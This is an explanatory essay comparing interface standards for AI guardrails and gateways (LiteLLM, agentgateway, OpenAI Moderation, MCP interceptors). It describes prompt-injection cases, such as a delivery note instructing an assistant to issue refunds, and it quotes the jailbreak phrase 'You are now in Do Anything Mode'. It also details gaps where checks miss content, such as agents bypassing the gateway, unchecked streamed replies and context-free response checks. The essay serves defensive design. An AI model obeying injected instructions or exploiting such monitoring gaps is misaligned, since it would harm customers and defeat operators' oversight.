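# Interface standards for interchangeable AI guardrails and security gateways

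## What guardrails and gateways do, and what an interface standard fixes

An AI guardrail is a software component that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls and returns either a decision or a changed version of the content. A security gateway sits between applications, models and tools, sends traffic to guardrails and enforces what they return. Guardrails differ in what they look for. API Evangelist's *AI Guardrails*, a catalogue of the field, lists prompt injection (text that slips unauthorised instructions to a model), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), leaks of personal data, toxic output and invented facts, among others.

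Most of these products came with their own interfaces, so connecting one to a gateway took custom work. For instance, a guardrail maker that wanted to work with the gateway LiteLLM traditionally had to write code for LiteLLM's repository, wait for its maintainers to accept it, and then keep it up to date. An interface standard is meant to make that work unnecessary through a shared specification of the messages that components exchange. It doesn't specify how the components work internally.

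### One request, from the customer to the tool and back

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a large language model. A customer types that order 4417 never arrived and adds a phone number. The shop's application does not send this text straight to the model. It sends it to a gateway, which packs the text into a message for a guardrail. That message and the reply to it make up one check call, and the decision in the reply is the verdict: allow, block or change. Here the guardrail finds nothing harmful but masks the phone number, so the gateway passes the altered text on to the model. (A guardrail that alters content is a mutator; one that only passes or fails it is a validator.)

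The model has no access to the shop's orders, so it writes a tool call, a structured request to run the order-lookup program with the number 4417. The gateway holds this request and makes a second check call, because a tool call can do things that text alone can't, such as cancelling an order. The guardrail allows it, the program runs, and a record comes back. The gateway has the record checked too, because somebody outside the shop may have written part of it. A delivery note, for example, could tell the assistant to ignore its instructions and issue a refund, and the model would process that note with the rest of its input. Once the record passes this third check, the model receives it and drafts an answer. After the draft passes a fourth check, the customer learns that the parcel is in a depot.

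Real products often run fewer than four checks. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a feature, in beta since August, that lets a business using Claude check the traffic on its own server. In an example much like the shop's, the server checks the prompt, the tool result and, if an administrator turns on a setting, the tool call, but the final answer goes to the user unchecked. Coverage can also depend on which guardrail sits behind the gateway. According to LiteLLM, its output check with Lakera's guardrail reads replies in one common message format and skips them in two others.

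*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only what passes through the point where it sits. A gateway in front of an AI agent receives tool requests in full detail, but the agent's code can also bypass it by opening a network connection directly or starting a tool as a local process. A shared format for check calls doesn't help in these cases because no check call is made.

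### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers separated access decisions from their enforcement long before language models existed. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy decision point as the component that "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies", and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions. The guardrail takes the first role and the gateway the second. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* follows this division, with the guardrail returning one of three actions and LiteLLM carrying it out. In Anthropic's feature, the customer's server returns allow or deny, and Anthropic's systems stop a denied request before it reaches the model.

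A verdict has no effect until something acts on it, so a buyer can't predict from a detector's accuracy alone how many unsafe actions a system will block or how many tasks it will complete. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tests a control layer that can allow, deny or transform a tool call, or ask a human to approve it. The experiment replayed 225 simulated runs, with deliberate misuse and faults mixed in, under five increasingly strict policies. The detector for leaked secrets stayed the same throughout, and it found 87.5% of the planted secrets even under the policy that enforced nothing. From the loosest policy to the strictest, the share of unsafe actions blocked rose from zero to 68.1%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. The tools were simulated and the faults frequent, so the exact figures won't carry over to production systems.

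Products also divide the two jobs differently. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's system, in which detectors only report findings and a separate policy manager chooses an action, such as masking or a warning. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) introduces a classifier of the same name that returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. Its users choose the threshold above which a score counts as a violation. An interface standard therefore has to specify which side of the check call holds the threshold.

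Wherever the threshold sits, the decision can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is harmless content that the guardrail flags; a miss is harmful content that it lets through. The usual measures, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also use, are:

- false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- false negative rate = harmful items passed ÷ all harmful items

Wu and colleagues ran 18 guardrail models on the same material and found that different models err in opposite directions. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged a lot of harmless content, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harmful content. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced models on user prompts, missed 9.58% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones.

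When harmful messages are rare, a guardrail with PolyGuard's error rates blocks more harmless messages than harmful ones. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day and 100 are harmful, the guardrail catches about 90 of those and also blocks about 900 harmless ones, so roughly ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes. Ordinary shop traffic may well be easier to classify than the benchmark, which is full of disguised attacks. The shop can raise the threshold to block fewer harmless messages, but then it misses more harmful ones.

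Better engineering cannot remove both errors for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a computable guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. A ban on printing any 16-digit number is easy to check, so the proof does not rule out a perfect guard for that policy. The proof also gives no estimate of how often real guardrails fail.

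### Three levels of interchangeability

When a vendor calls its guardrail a drop-in replacement, it could be promising any of three things.

1. **Format.** The replacement accepts and returns the same messages.
2. **Meaning.** Its labels and scores mean the same. "Harassment" covers the same conduct, and 0.8 expresses the same thing on the same scale.
3. **Behaviour.** It makes similar decisions on the same traffic. "Similar" needs a tolerance, which the buyer has to choose.

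Format is the easy part to standardize. To connect its Prisma AIRS product to Claude, Palo Alto Networks tells customers to paste a web address into a settings page and add a key.

Suppose the shop now replaces guardrail A with guardrail B. Both accept the same check call and return a label and a score from 0 to 1, so the swap takes a minute. The gateway blocks any message that scores 0.8 or more. Then a customer writes, "If this parcel is late again I'll strangle your courier." A's score is the estimated probability that the text breaks the policy, and A would have returned "violence, 0.9". B's score grades how severe the violence is, and a threat ranks well below a massacre, so B returns "violence, 0.4" and the gateway lets the message through. No error appears, because every message was well formed. B matches A in format but not in meaning or behaviour. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would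 catch this message, but it would also change the outcome for an unknown number of others.

A guardrail can also be good at detecting harmful prompts but poor at naming the type of harm. In tests by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard-8B was the best of 18 models at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an F1 score of 91.17%. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught.) The same model scored only 16.63% at naming the category of harm, while the best model on that task, from OpenAI, scored 62.25%. A guardrail whose categories don't match the benchmark's nine will score badly on this task even if its judgement is sound, so the low score may be due as much to mismatched lists as to mistakes. Either way, if the shop switched to a guardrail that blocks nearly the same messages, its monthly count of incidents by type could become meaningless.

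A shared definition of harm does not guarantee the same behaviour either. Ovalle and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, the written safety policy that Iris Content Guard had learned in training. The two scored almost the same on harmful requests, with F1 scores of 88.5% for DeepSeek and 88.8% for Iris. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless requests. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. They explain that a reasoning model's scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also misses many real violations. In the shop, which gets 100 harmful messages a day, Iris would catch 79 and DeepSeek 47, with about the same number of customers wrongly blocked.

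The company behind Iris also built the benchmark, which is a reason to be careful about the ranking. But the ranking doesn't have to be fully accurate to show anyone swapping guardrails that two products with the same policy and the same headline score can behave very differently once a customer sets a limit on false alarms.

### Kinds of standard

An interface standard mainly covers format. It can list the permitted verdicts, and it may touch on meaning by defining what a field is for, but other kinds of document mostly cover meaning and behaviour. A hazard taxonomy lists and defines categories of harm to give them a shared meaning. A performance standard would set a bar for behaviour, such as requiring a guardrail to catch 90% of the harmful items in a named test set while flagging no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers who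 in an organisation answers for risks, how often managers review them and which records they keep. It governs the organisation rather than the product, so a company can satisfy it and still run a poor guardrail.

Access control, a neighbouring field, already has a finished standard for the interface between the component that makes a decision and the one that enforces it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) specifies how an enforcement point asks a decision point whether Alice may read account 123, and how the true or false answer is returned. It doesn't cover the policy language or the architecture of the decision point, so two conforming products can give opposite answers about Alice. This does little harm in access control, because the customer writes the rules and can write the same ones into a new product. But much of what a guardrail treats as harmful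 is determined by the weights of a trained model, which the customer can't move to a competitor's product. I think this is the main reason the access-control precedent makes guardrail interfaces look better than they are.

Authorization API 1.0 is a formal standard, meaning that a standards body has adopted it through a set procedure. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification* (2025) opened 60 days of public review, to be followed by a 14-day members' vote. A final specification protects implementers against intellectual-property claims and cannot be revised. A de facto standard is an interface that others copy because it is widely used. LiteLLM's guardrail interface is becoming one. LiteLLM published a description that any vendor can build to without permission, and Fiddler, which sells monitoring for AI systems, and Pillar Security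 have both done so. But LiteLLM still labels the interface a beta and can change it without a vote. Anthropic's hooks also have a published format, which Anthropic alone controls.

### The products of late 2026 and three claims about them

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products on 20 November 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell guardrails as cloud services. Some security companies entered the market through acquisitions, with Check Point now selling the former Lakera Guard and F5 the former CalypsoAI. Fortinet sells a gateway with built-in guardrails. Open-source options include NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Llama Guard. Separate gateways include LiteLLM, Envoy AI Gateway and agentgateway. AI providers differ in whose guardrail they will enforce. Mint Security contrasts Anthropic's hooks, which call a server the customer chooses, with the filters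 that Google and Microsoft supply for their own assistants.

Three claims about common interfaces for these products need testing. The first is that common interfaces make safety checks auditable. If every gateway wrote decision records in the same format, with each log entry stating what was checked, which component checked it and the verdict, an outsider could reconstruct what happened to the courier threat and compare one company's records with another's. For that comparison to work, the companies would also have to mean the same things by the terms in their records.

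The second claim is that common interfaces increase competition, because a customer that can replace its guardrail by changing a web address can switch suppliers more easily. How easily it can switch depends on how much retesting it must do before trusting the new product's decisions.

The third claim is that a common interface may entrench a minimal notion of safety. Once contracts and regulations refer to a standard check call, a company might count as safe because a guardrail returned "allow" for each message, even if that guardrail checked for very little.

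## What a safety-check call contains

A guardrail can check only the information the gateway sends in the call, and its response limits what the gateway can do next. LiteLLM's Generic Guardrail API sends more information than most competing interfaces, so its fields are a useful basis for comparing the others.

### LiteLLM's interface, field by field

A guardrail maker that builds to LiteLLM's interface sets up one web address, and LiteLLM posts a message to it for every check. Applications write to models in several formats, so LiteLLM first takes each request apart and sorts the pieces into fields:

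- `texts` is a list of all the plain text that LiteLLM extracted.
- `images` holds pictures, encoded as characters.
- `tools` holds the definitions of the tools the model may use. For the shop's order lookup, the entry gives the tool's name, describes what it does and states that it needs an order number.
- `tool_calls` holds the calls that the model has actually written, such as a lookup of order 4417.
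- `structured_messages` holds the full conversation in OpenAI's chat format. Each message has a role, so the guardrail can tell the shop's standing instructions from the customer's words.
- `request_data` identifies the caller by user number, email address, team and organisation.
- `input_type` is either "request" or "response", depending on which way the traffic is going.

The message also carries an identifier for the individual model call and another that links the calls of one conversation. A last field holds the vendor's own settings, which still differ between products. Pillar Security's settings all begin with `plr_`. Fiddler's have an entry for each check, with one value that turns the check on and another that sets whether it masks or blocks. A customer who moves from Pillar to Fiddler has to rewrite these settings by hand and can easily miss a mistake. For example, the line `pii: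 true` enables nothing in Fiddler's format, although it looks as if it turns on the check for personal data.

The guardrail returns one of three actions. `NONE` lets the request proceed unchanged. `BLOCKED` makes LiteLLM stop the request with an error, and the guardrail must give a reason. `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` lets the request proceed with the changed texts, images or messages the guardrail returns. The reply has no field for a harm category or a score, so a guardrail can report "violence, 0.9" only as text in the reason.

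A guardrail that changes texts must return the same number of texts in the same order, because LiteLLM puts them back by position. It can instead return rewritten messages, one for each message it received. If the number of messages differs, the returned list replaces the whole conversation, so the model won't receive a message that the guardrail dropped by accident.

The interface has no field for a changed tool call, although LiteLLM lists changing tool-call arguments among its uses. When Fiddler finds personal data or a secret in a tool call, it blocks the call instead of redacting them, because a program will act on whatever arguments it receives. For example, an email tool that received "[REDACTED EMAIL]" in place of an address would try to send a message there.

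A guardrail may accept a field without checking it. Fiddler accepts everything LiteLLM sends but scans only the texts and tool-call arguments. It ignores images and tool definitions. It uses the full messages only to put the newest text first when a conversation exceeds its length limit, 50,000 characters by default.

The list of fields also doesn't specify what LiteLLM puts into each one. Before version 1.97.0, LiteLLM left the results of tool calls out of `texts` and included them only in the full messages. A guardrail that scanned the same fields as Fiddler's would therefore not have inspected the shop's delivery note, which contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, even though the guardrail and LiteLLM would both have followed the interface correctly.

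### Four other interfaces

Solo.io's *Guardrail Webhook API* serves several related gateways, including kgateway and Gloo Gateway. (A webhook is a web address that one program calls when something happens in another.) It uses separate addresses for requests and responses, while LiteLLM uses one address and a field for the direction. Its messages also contain much less information than LiteLLM's. According to Fiddler's *AgentGateway Guardrails*, agentgateway, which uses this interface, strips each message down to its role and text before calling the webhook. If the shop's assistant wrote a tool call to cancel an order, the guardrail would not receive it.

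The guardrail can pass, mask or reject the content, and the gateway infers which from the shape of the reply. An empty reply means pass, a plain string in the `body` field means reject, and a list of messages in the same field means mask. This makes the format brittle. agentgateway's *Custom webhooks* warns that an extra field in a pass, such as a score, causes an error, and by default an error makes the gateway refuse the request, even though the guardrail passed it. The guardrail can put the score outside the part of the reply that holds the action, but the gateway ignores it there.

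In IBM and Red Hat's interface, detectors report what they find and the caller decides what to do about it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* describes an orchestrator, built on an IBM open-source project, that calls separate detectors. It sends each detector a list of texts and some settings, for example to look for credit card numbers and email addresses. The detector returns the location and type of each finding, with a score. The request body has no field for the speaker's role or the user's identity, so it doesn't distinguish a system instruction from a customer's message.

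Red Hat now labels the orchestrator as legacy and tells customers to use NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails instead. NeMo can connect to outside detection frameworks, so existing detectors may well stay in use after the orchestrator is gone.

An application sends text or images to OpenAI's *Moderation* service, which returns a `flagged` value of true or false. The service also returns a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and indicates whether each score applies to the text or the image. OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals for the application's own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block. None of the categories covers personal data, and the service can't return an edited version of the text.

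The smallest of the five is a vendor's proposal, SafePrompt's *AI Security Has No Standard API. That Needs to Change*. It suggests that an application should send a prompt, with an optional session token, and receive a true-or-false value called `safe`. The reply also includes a confidence score, two processing details, and any threats found, which are named from a shared list of nine. All nine names describe attacks, such as jailbreaks, invisible text and attempts to extract the system's instructions. The list has no name for toxic language or a customer's own card number.

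SafePrompt argues that with a shared interface, a customer could replace a failed vendor in an hour instead of weeks. But the code sample meant to show this imports SafePrompt's own software package, so a customer who copied it would still have to change code to switch vendors. Calling the proposed web address directly would avoid that problem.

A contract this small can work in a product. Cloud APIM's gateway uses one only for requests, sending a list of messages to a webhook that returns a `result` of true or false. That is enough for a validator, but a mutator must return altered text. Of the five interfaces in the table below, only LiteLLM's and Solo.io's allow this.

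| Interface | What goes in | What comes back | Changed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Texts, images, tool calls, user details; on requests, also tool definitions and full messages | One of three actions; a reason if blocked | Texts, images or messages |
| agentgateway (Solo.io webhook) | Role and text of the request messages, or of the reply | Pass, mask or reject; optional reason | Text |
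| Red Hat (detector) | Texts and detector settings | Position, type and score of each finding; no verdict | None |
| OpenAI (moderation) | Text or images | An overall flag; a flag, a score and input types for each of 13 categories | None |
| SafePrompt (proposal) | One prompt; optional session token | Safe or not; threat names; confidence | None |

### The same message through two interfaces

Suppose a customer types "My SSN is 123-45-6789", which gives away a US Social Security number. With the fields that don't matter here left out, LiteLLM sends:

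```json
{"input_type": "request", "texts": ["My SSN is 123-45-6789"]}
```

A guardrail that masks personal data replies:

```json
{"action": "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED", "texts": ["My SSN is <US_SSN>"]}
```

LiteLLM swaps in the new text and passes it to the model. A detector built to IBM and Red Hat's interface would instead receive:

```json
{"contents": ["My SSN is 123-45-6789"],
 "detector_params": {"regex": ["us-social-security-number"]}}
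```

The core of its reply is a finding:

```json
{"start": 10, "end": 21, "text": "123-45-6789",
 "detection_type": "pii", "score": 1.0}
```

The numbers 10 and 21 mark where the Social Security number begins and ends, counting characters from zero. "pii" stands for personally identifiable information. In Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety*, a detector run on the same sentence also reports personal data, with a score of 1.0.

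Suppose the shop writes a translator to use this detector behind LiteLLM. The translator can replace the characters between the two positions with a placeholder and return `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, but the score is lost because LiteLLM's reply has no field for it. The detector doesn't set a score threshold or choose between masking and blocking, so the shop has to decide both. It also has to decide what to do if the same text contains a jailbreak, because the detector can report both findings but LiteLLM accepts only one action for the whole message.

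LiteLLM already supplies a translator for these detectors, but it discards more of their output than it has to. LiteLLM's *IBM Guardrails* describes blocking a request when a finding scores above a chosen threshold, and the documented options don't include masking. The customer with the Social Security number would get an error, even though the detector had reported which eleven characters to remove. In LiteLLM's example, the phrase "You are now in Do Anything Mode" scores 0.858 as a jailbreak. A threshold of 0.8 blocks the request, but at 0.9 it would pass with the same verdict as a message with no finding.

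Translating in the other direction is harder. Given "My SSN is <US_SSN>", a translator can find the position by comparing the old and new texts, and it can guess the type from the placeholder. But it has no score to pass on, and writing 1.0 would report a certainty that the guardrail didn't provide. If the guardrail had returned `BLOCKED`, there would be no changed text to compare, so the translator would have to mark the whole sentence as the finding.

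The outgoing message to the detector also carries less information, with no fields for images, roles or the user's identity. Suppose the shop lets payroll staff, but not customers, enter Social Security numbers. A guardrail on LiteLLM's interface can apply that rule because it receives the user's details. A detector that receives only the text can't, so the gateway would have to apply the rule.

### Adapters in a library

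Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* describes another approach, a software library that doesn't require guardrail makers to agree on anything. The library runs inside the programmer's own application. The programmer picks a guardrail by name, passes text to a function called `validate` and reads the result from a value called `valid`. The function uses an adapter for each guardrail, which prepares the text, runs the model and converts its answer. To try a different guardrail, the programmer changes the name and supplies any settings the new one needs.

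With a network interface such as LiteLLM's, the guardrail maker writes an adapter for each interface it wants to support. Fiddler maintains separate adapters for agentgateway, Kong and LiteLLM because each gateway packs its messages differently and expects a different kind of answer. With a library such as any-guardrail, Mozilla.ai does this work, and it expects to keep adding guardrails indefinitely. A network interface also lets a company change the address behind it without touching the application, and the two sides can use different programming languages. A library only helps programs that can load it, but that is not a major drawback for researchers comparing models, the use Mozilla.ai had in mind.

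Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails*, the library's catalogue, now lists about 40 entries, and an adapter has to reconcile the different scales they use. One service grades severity from 0 to 7, another guardrail has three levels, and some judge models give scores from 1 to 5. An adapter can convert all of these to a true-or-false value, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

The classifiers' inputs are harder to reconcile. Many need only one piece of text. Others judge a prompt together with its response, one needs a second text for comparison, and several need a written policy or marking scheme. If the application passes only the response, an adapter cannot reconstruct the prompt.

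### A reply that is harmful only after its question

LiteLLM's network interface has the same gap. It passes the full messages and tool definitions only to checks on requests. A check on a response gets the reply's text, any tool calls in it and the user's details, but not the preceding conversation.

Suppose the shop also sells cleaning products, and a customer asks whether she can use its bleach together with its acid descaler. The assistant answers, "Yes, that works well. Leave them on for ten minutes, then rinse." Mixing bleach and acid releases poisonous chlorine gas, so this answer could put her in hospital. But the answer names neither product, so the guardrail that checks it receives two sentences that would be good advice about two harmless products.

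The check on the request doesn't help either, because the customer asked a sensible safety question that the shop wants answered. Both checks can correctly classify what they received and still let the dangerous advice through. A more accurate detector would do no better, since whether the reply is harmful depends on the question it answers. A guardrail could block every reply that doesn't name its subject, but many ordinary answers leave the subject out too.

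Tool calls have a similar problem. Suppose the assistant writes a call to a tool named `close` with the number 4417. In one system that might close a support ticket, and in another it might delete a customer's account. The tool's definition would show what the call does, but the check on the response doesn't receive it. A guardrail could keep a list of each customer's tools, but someone would have to update the list whenever a tool changes.

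agentgateway sends only the model's reply to its response webhook, so it has the same blind spot. It can attach some details of the original call as headers, such as the user's identity. The variables that describe the request to the model, however, are available only when it checks requests.

A guardrail can get around the gap by storing the question when it checks the request and looking it up when the reply arrives, using the identifier that LiteLLM gives each model call. This works only if the shop turns on both checks and both reach servers that share the same memory. The guardrail company also has to keep customers' questions for at least a few seconds, which some shops may not allow. Storing the question also complicates recovery from a lost connection. LiteLLM can resend a check, but it recommends this only for guardrails that are safe to call twice on the same input, such as classifiers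 that keep nothing between calls.

The shop could also run the check inside the gateway. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes a plug-in that can check both requests and responses, and that receives the body of the request along with the content to check. When checking a response, it could therefore read the bleach question alongside the answer. The gateway can supply this context, but the network interface has no field for it on responses. However, the plug-in would work only in LiteLLM.

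An interface can also send the conversation with every call. Datadog's AI Guard receives the full sequence of messages in a model call, including tool calls. In Datadog's example, a user's message contains an order to shut down, and the model responds with a tool call that would run the shutdown command. AI Guard receives both and returns the action `ABORT` with an explanation.

Adding an optional field for the conversation to LiteLLM's response checks would be a small change to the format, but it would make each message longer and send more personal data to an outside company. It also wouldn't help customers whose guardrail ignores the field, as Fiddler's mostly does on requests. A buyer who cares about cases like the bleach answer should therefore ask whether the guardrail judges the question and answer together, and test it with similar pairs.

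### Streamed replies and images

Many assistants stream their replies, so the customer reads the first words while the model is still writing the rest. Masking or blocking a reply is little use once she has read the original. Fiddler found that when a reply streams through LiteLLM, the first piece reaches the customer after about a second, while Fiddler's check can take around twelve. At the default settings, a block arrives as an error after the complete text, and a masked version never replaces what she has read.

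agentgateway's *About guardrails* describes a compromise. By default, the gateway doesn't check streamed replies at all. If an administrator turns streaming checks on, it holds back text until it has 1,024 bytes, roughly a long paragraph, has the guardrail check that portion and then releases it. A rejection ends the stream, though the customer keeps whatever the gateway released earlier. A mask has no effect: the original text goes out, with no error to the customer and no guardrail event on record. So the reply that protects a Social Security number in an ordinary response does nothing in a streamed one, and the shop would have to tell its guardrail to reject instead.

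When text is checked in portions, a portion might also end in the middle of a card number. LiteLLM has a mode for this that masks text as it streams, but it relies on the guardrail to return the number of characters to hold back until the next portion arrives. Fiddler's service doesn't return that number yet. When Fiddler tested the mode, the text was masked, but the reply was cut short and the stream ended in a connection error. An interface designed for complete texts therefore needs extra fields to handle streams properly.

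With OpenAI's service, the scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the model has finished. To act on them before the customer reads anything, an application has to hold back the whole reply.

Fewer interfaces support images than text. LiteLLM can send images and receive altered ones back, while Solo.io's webhook, the Red Hat detectors and SafePrompt's proposal handle only text. OpenAI accepts images, but only six of its 13 categories apply to them. For the other seven, which include hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, an image sent without text gets a score of 0. This means the service didn't check the image for that category, but a gateway that kept only the scores would treat it as a clean result. A separate field lists which inputs each score applies to, which prevents this mistake as long as a translator doesn't drop the field.

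## When checks run, in what order, and what happens when one fails

The interfaces above define the messages in a single check call. A gateway with several guardrails also needs rules for when to call each one, which to call first, and what to do if one never replies. The most detailed draft rules come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. The application runs an MCP client, which reaches each tool through an MCP server.

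MCP's interceptor proposal would let a server offer checks much as it offers tools. Sambhav Kothari of Bloomberg filed it in November 2025 as SEP-1763, a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which MCP requires for any new feature. A revised text, pull request 2624, superseded it in April 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* names five leads for the group in charge, three from Bloomberg and one each from Saxo Bank and Nordstrom. None of these companies is a guardrail vendor. According to AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP, Bloomberg wants to prevent leaks of non-public information and unauthorised financial advice, among other things, and to apply the same safeguards wherever data passes between systems.

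### What an interceptor declares

Each interceptor is either a validator or a mutator, and it attaches to one or more events. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) lists the events in the original proposal. Most are requests from a client to a server, such as listing the available tools, calling one or reading a file. Others go from server to client, such as a request for information from the user. An interceptor could block a server's request for a customer's bank details before the customer sees it. The list also includes calls to the language model itself, which are outside MCP.

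A client finds the available interceptors with a method called `interceptors/list` and runs one with `interceptor/invoke`. In the revised draft, the shop's phone-number masker could declare itself like this:

```json
{"name": "phone-masker",
 "type": "mutation",
 "hook": {"events": ["tools/call"], "phase": "request"},
 "mode": "enforce",
 "failOpen": false,
 "priorityHint": -1000}
```

The `hook` attaches the check to tool calls before they reach the tool. The last three fields set whether the check's result takes effect, what happens if the check fails and its place in the running order. A validator returns true or false, a severity and a list of messages. Only the severity "error" blocks anything. A mutator returns the new content and whether it changed.

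The event at which a check runs can matter as much as the quality of the check. Suppose the shop's server includes a refund tool that the customer assistant shouldn't use. A mutator can delete the tool from the server's tool list, so the model never receives its name and a hidden instruction has no refund tool to invoke. Alternatively, a validator can block the refund when the model attempts it. WorkOS reports that implementers disagree about which is better. Hiding the tool is the stronger defence against injected text, but only a check on the call can consider the arguments, for example to allow refunds of up to $20.

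The shop should probably do both. The July 2026 version of MCP lets clients cache these lists (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The New MCP Roadmap*), so a client with an old copy might still call a tool that the shop has since hidden.

### Redaction before or after a leak check

Suppose a customer wants the courier to phone her on 555-0142. The model includes this request in a call to the courier company's tool. The shop has two interceptors for outgoing tool calls. A mutator masks phone numbers, and a validator blocks any call containing personal data. The outcome depends on which runs first.

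| Order | What the leak check receives | Verdict | What the courier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, then check | "Please phone her on [PHONE]" | Allow | The masked request |
| Check, then mask | "Please phone her on 555-0142" | Block | Nothing |

Both components work correctly in both rows, with the same settings. If 1,000 customers a month made this request, the shop would record no blocked leaks with the first order and 1,000 with the second. (Neither order gets the customer her phone call, which is a problem with the policy.)

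In the MCP proposal, the order depends on which way data crosses a trust boundary, the point where it passes between systems that don't fully trust each other. According to WorkOS, the sender mutates data before validating it, while the receiver validates it before mutating it. The request to the courier would therefore go out with the number masked.

The sender runs mutators first so that the validator checks exactly what is sent. If mutators ran last, a step that looks up the customer's address and appends it to delivery requests would do so after every request had passed the leak check. Incoming messages go through the validator first, because a mutator could remove an attack before it was detected. If the courier returned a note with a hidden refund instruction and a mutator cleaned it first, the validator would find nothing. The shop would be safe from that note but would have no record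 that the courier's system was sending attacks.

The rule is less clear for a gateway. *Implement Go interceptor chain* (Degiorgio, 2026) runs validators before mutators on requests and after them on responses. That is right for a server, which receives requests and sends responses. On a client it would be backwards, and the shop would block the customer's request. A gateway receives each request from the application and then sends it to the tool, so it could reasonably follow either order, or validate twice. Two gateways with identical guardrails could therefore give opposite verdicts if they used different orders.

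The same code partly solves the problem of the bleach answer, which was harmful only in light of the question. A reviewer asked for response checks to have access to the original request, and Degiorgio added it. So far this is a convenience in one Go library, and a guardrail that relied on it would need every other client to provide the original request too.

Validators can run in parallel because they don't change the data. Mutators run one at a time, starting with the lowest priority number. A mutator can have different priority numbers for outgoing and incoming data. For example, redaction should run before compression on outgoing data and after decompression on incoming data, because a redactor can't find a phone number in compressed data.

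If two mutators have the same priority number, the original proposal runs them in alphabetical order by name. This is a sensible tie-break, but swapping products can change the order. Suppose the shop has a redactor named `acme-redactor` and a mutator named `note-translator` with equal priority, so the redactor runs first. If the shop replaces the redactor with an otherwise identical one named `zeta-redactor`, the translator runs first and receives the unmasked text, which it may send to an outside translation service.

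### The dispute over observers

The original proposal had a third type of interceptor, the observer, which recorded traffic and could never block it. *Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026) removed this type in April and gave validators and mutators an audit mode instead. In audit mode, a validator logs violations without blocking them, and a mutator computes its change but doesn't apply it.

Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank, another of the group's leads, objected that the result matters for a validator, which is a gate, and for a mutator, which is a step in a pipeline, whereas an observer only takes data in. He found it strange to express an observer as a validator whose result is ignored, and more complicated than having three types. He also thought it would make observers harder to put in order, and pointed out that three types would match Kubernetes, a system for running software across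 many machines.

Degiorgio replied that the industry was already settling on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs, measurements and traces, and that a second format inside MCP could cause a split. He also argued that a company often wants to run a new check silently, find out what it would have blocked, and then switch it on. With audit mode this takes a change to one field, but an observer would have to become a different type of component even though its logic stayed the same. In audit mode, validators still run in parallel and each mutator keeps its place in the queue.

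Degiorgio has the better case on interchangeability. The hard part of replacing a guardrail is finding out how the new one behaves on the customer's own traffic. With audit mode, the shop can run guardrail B alongside guardrail A for a month, enforce only A's verdicts, and compare the two. Before B's verdicts had any effect, the shop would discover that B lets through the threat to strangle the courier. An observer could collect the same traffic, but it has no standard way to report the verdict it would have given.

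Pedersen's complaint still identifies a real drawback. In the revised draft, the `audit-logger` component, which used to be an observer, is a validator in audit mode, although it only keeps a log. Validators return true or false, so the logger presumably has to return "valid" for everything. Anyone who later counts validations would have to know that these weren't safety checks. The draft also sets `failOpen` to true for the logger, because a validator's failure can stop a request, which an observer's never could. If a developer forgot that field, a full disk on the logging server might take the shop's assistant offline.

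The two-type design, with only validators and mutators, prevailed. Bloomberg (2026) presented it in slides for an MCP developers' meeting in April, and the charter describes the same two types. Outside the group, WorkOS still described three types in July. It suggested that companies build their own interceptors on that pattern so that moving to the finished standard would be "a rename rather than a redesign". Companies that did so would now have to redesign their observers slightly, because the two-type design has no observer type.

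MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026) describes how the revision affected an existing product, an agent that sits beside MCP servers and inspects their traffic. The agent already had blocking and audit modes, so the team only had to change the terminology for those. The team also had to reorganise how the agent described events, make its checks discoverable and add mutators. It finished the most urgent work and planned to keep following the draft, which it described as still in flux.

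### What the April revision took out

The original proposal contained detailed formats for the content of every event, but Degiorgio's revision removed them. This matters little for MCP's own operations, because the main MCP specification already defines the format of a tool call. A validator that inspects tool calls can rely on that definition with any client.

MCP doesn't define calls to the language model, so the original proposal included a format for them based on common chat interfaces. Without that format, which the revision drops, one gateway could send the full conversation and another only the latest message, and both could call the event `llm/completion`. The revision also allows custom events, whose content is up to whoever creates them. Bloomberg promised in its April slides that interceptors could catch any event "with a standardized payload", but the draft no longer provides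 one for prompts and replies, which most guardrails were built to check. Guardrail makers would again have to write an adapter for each gateway.

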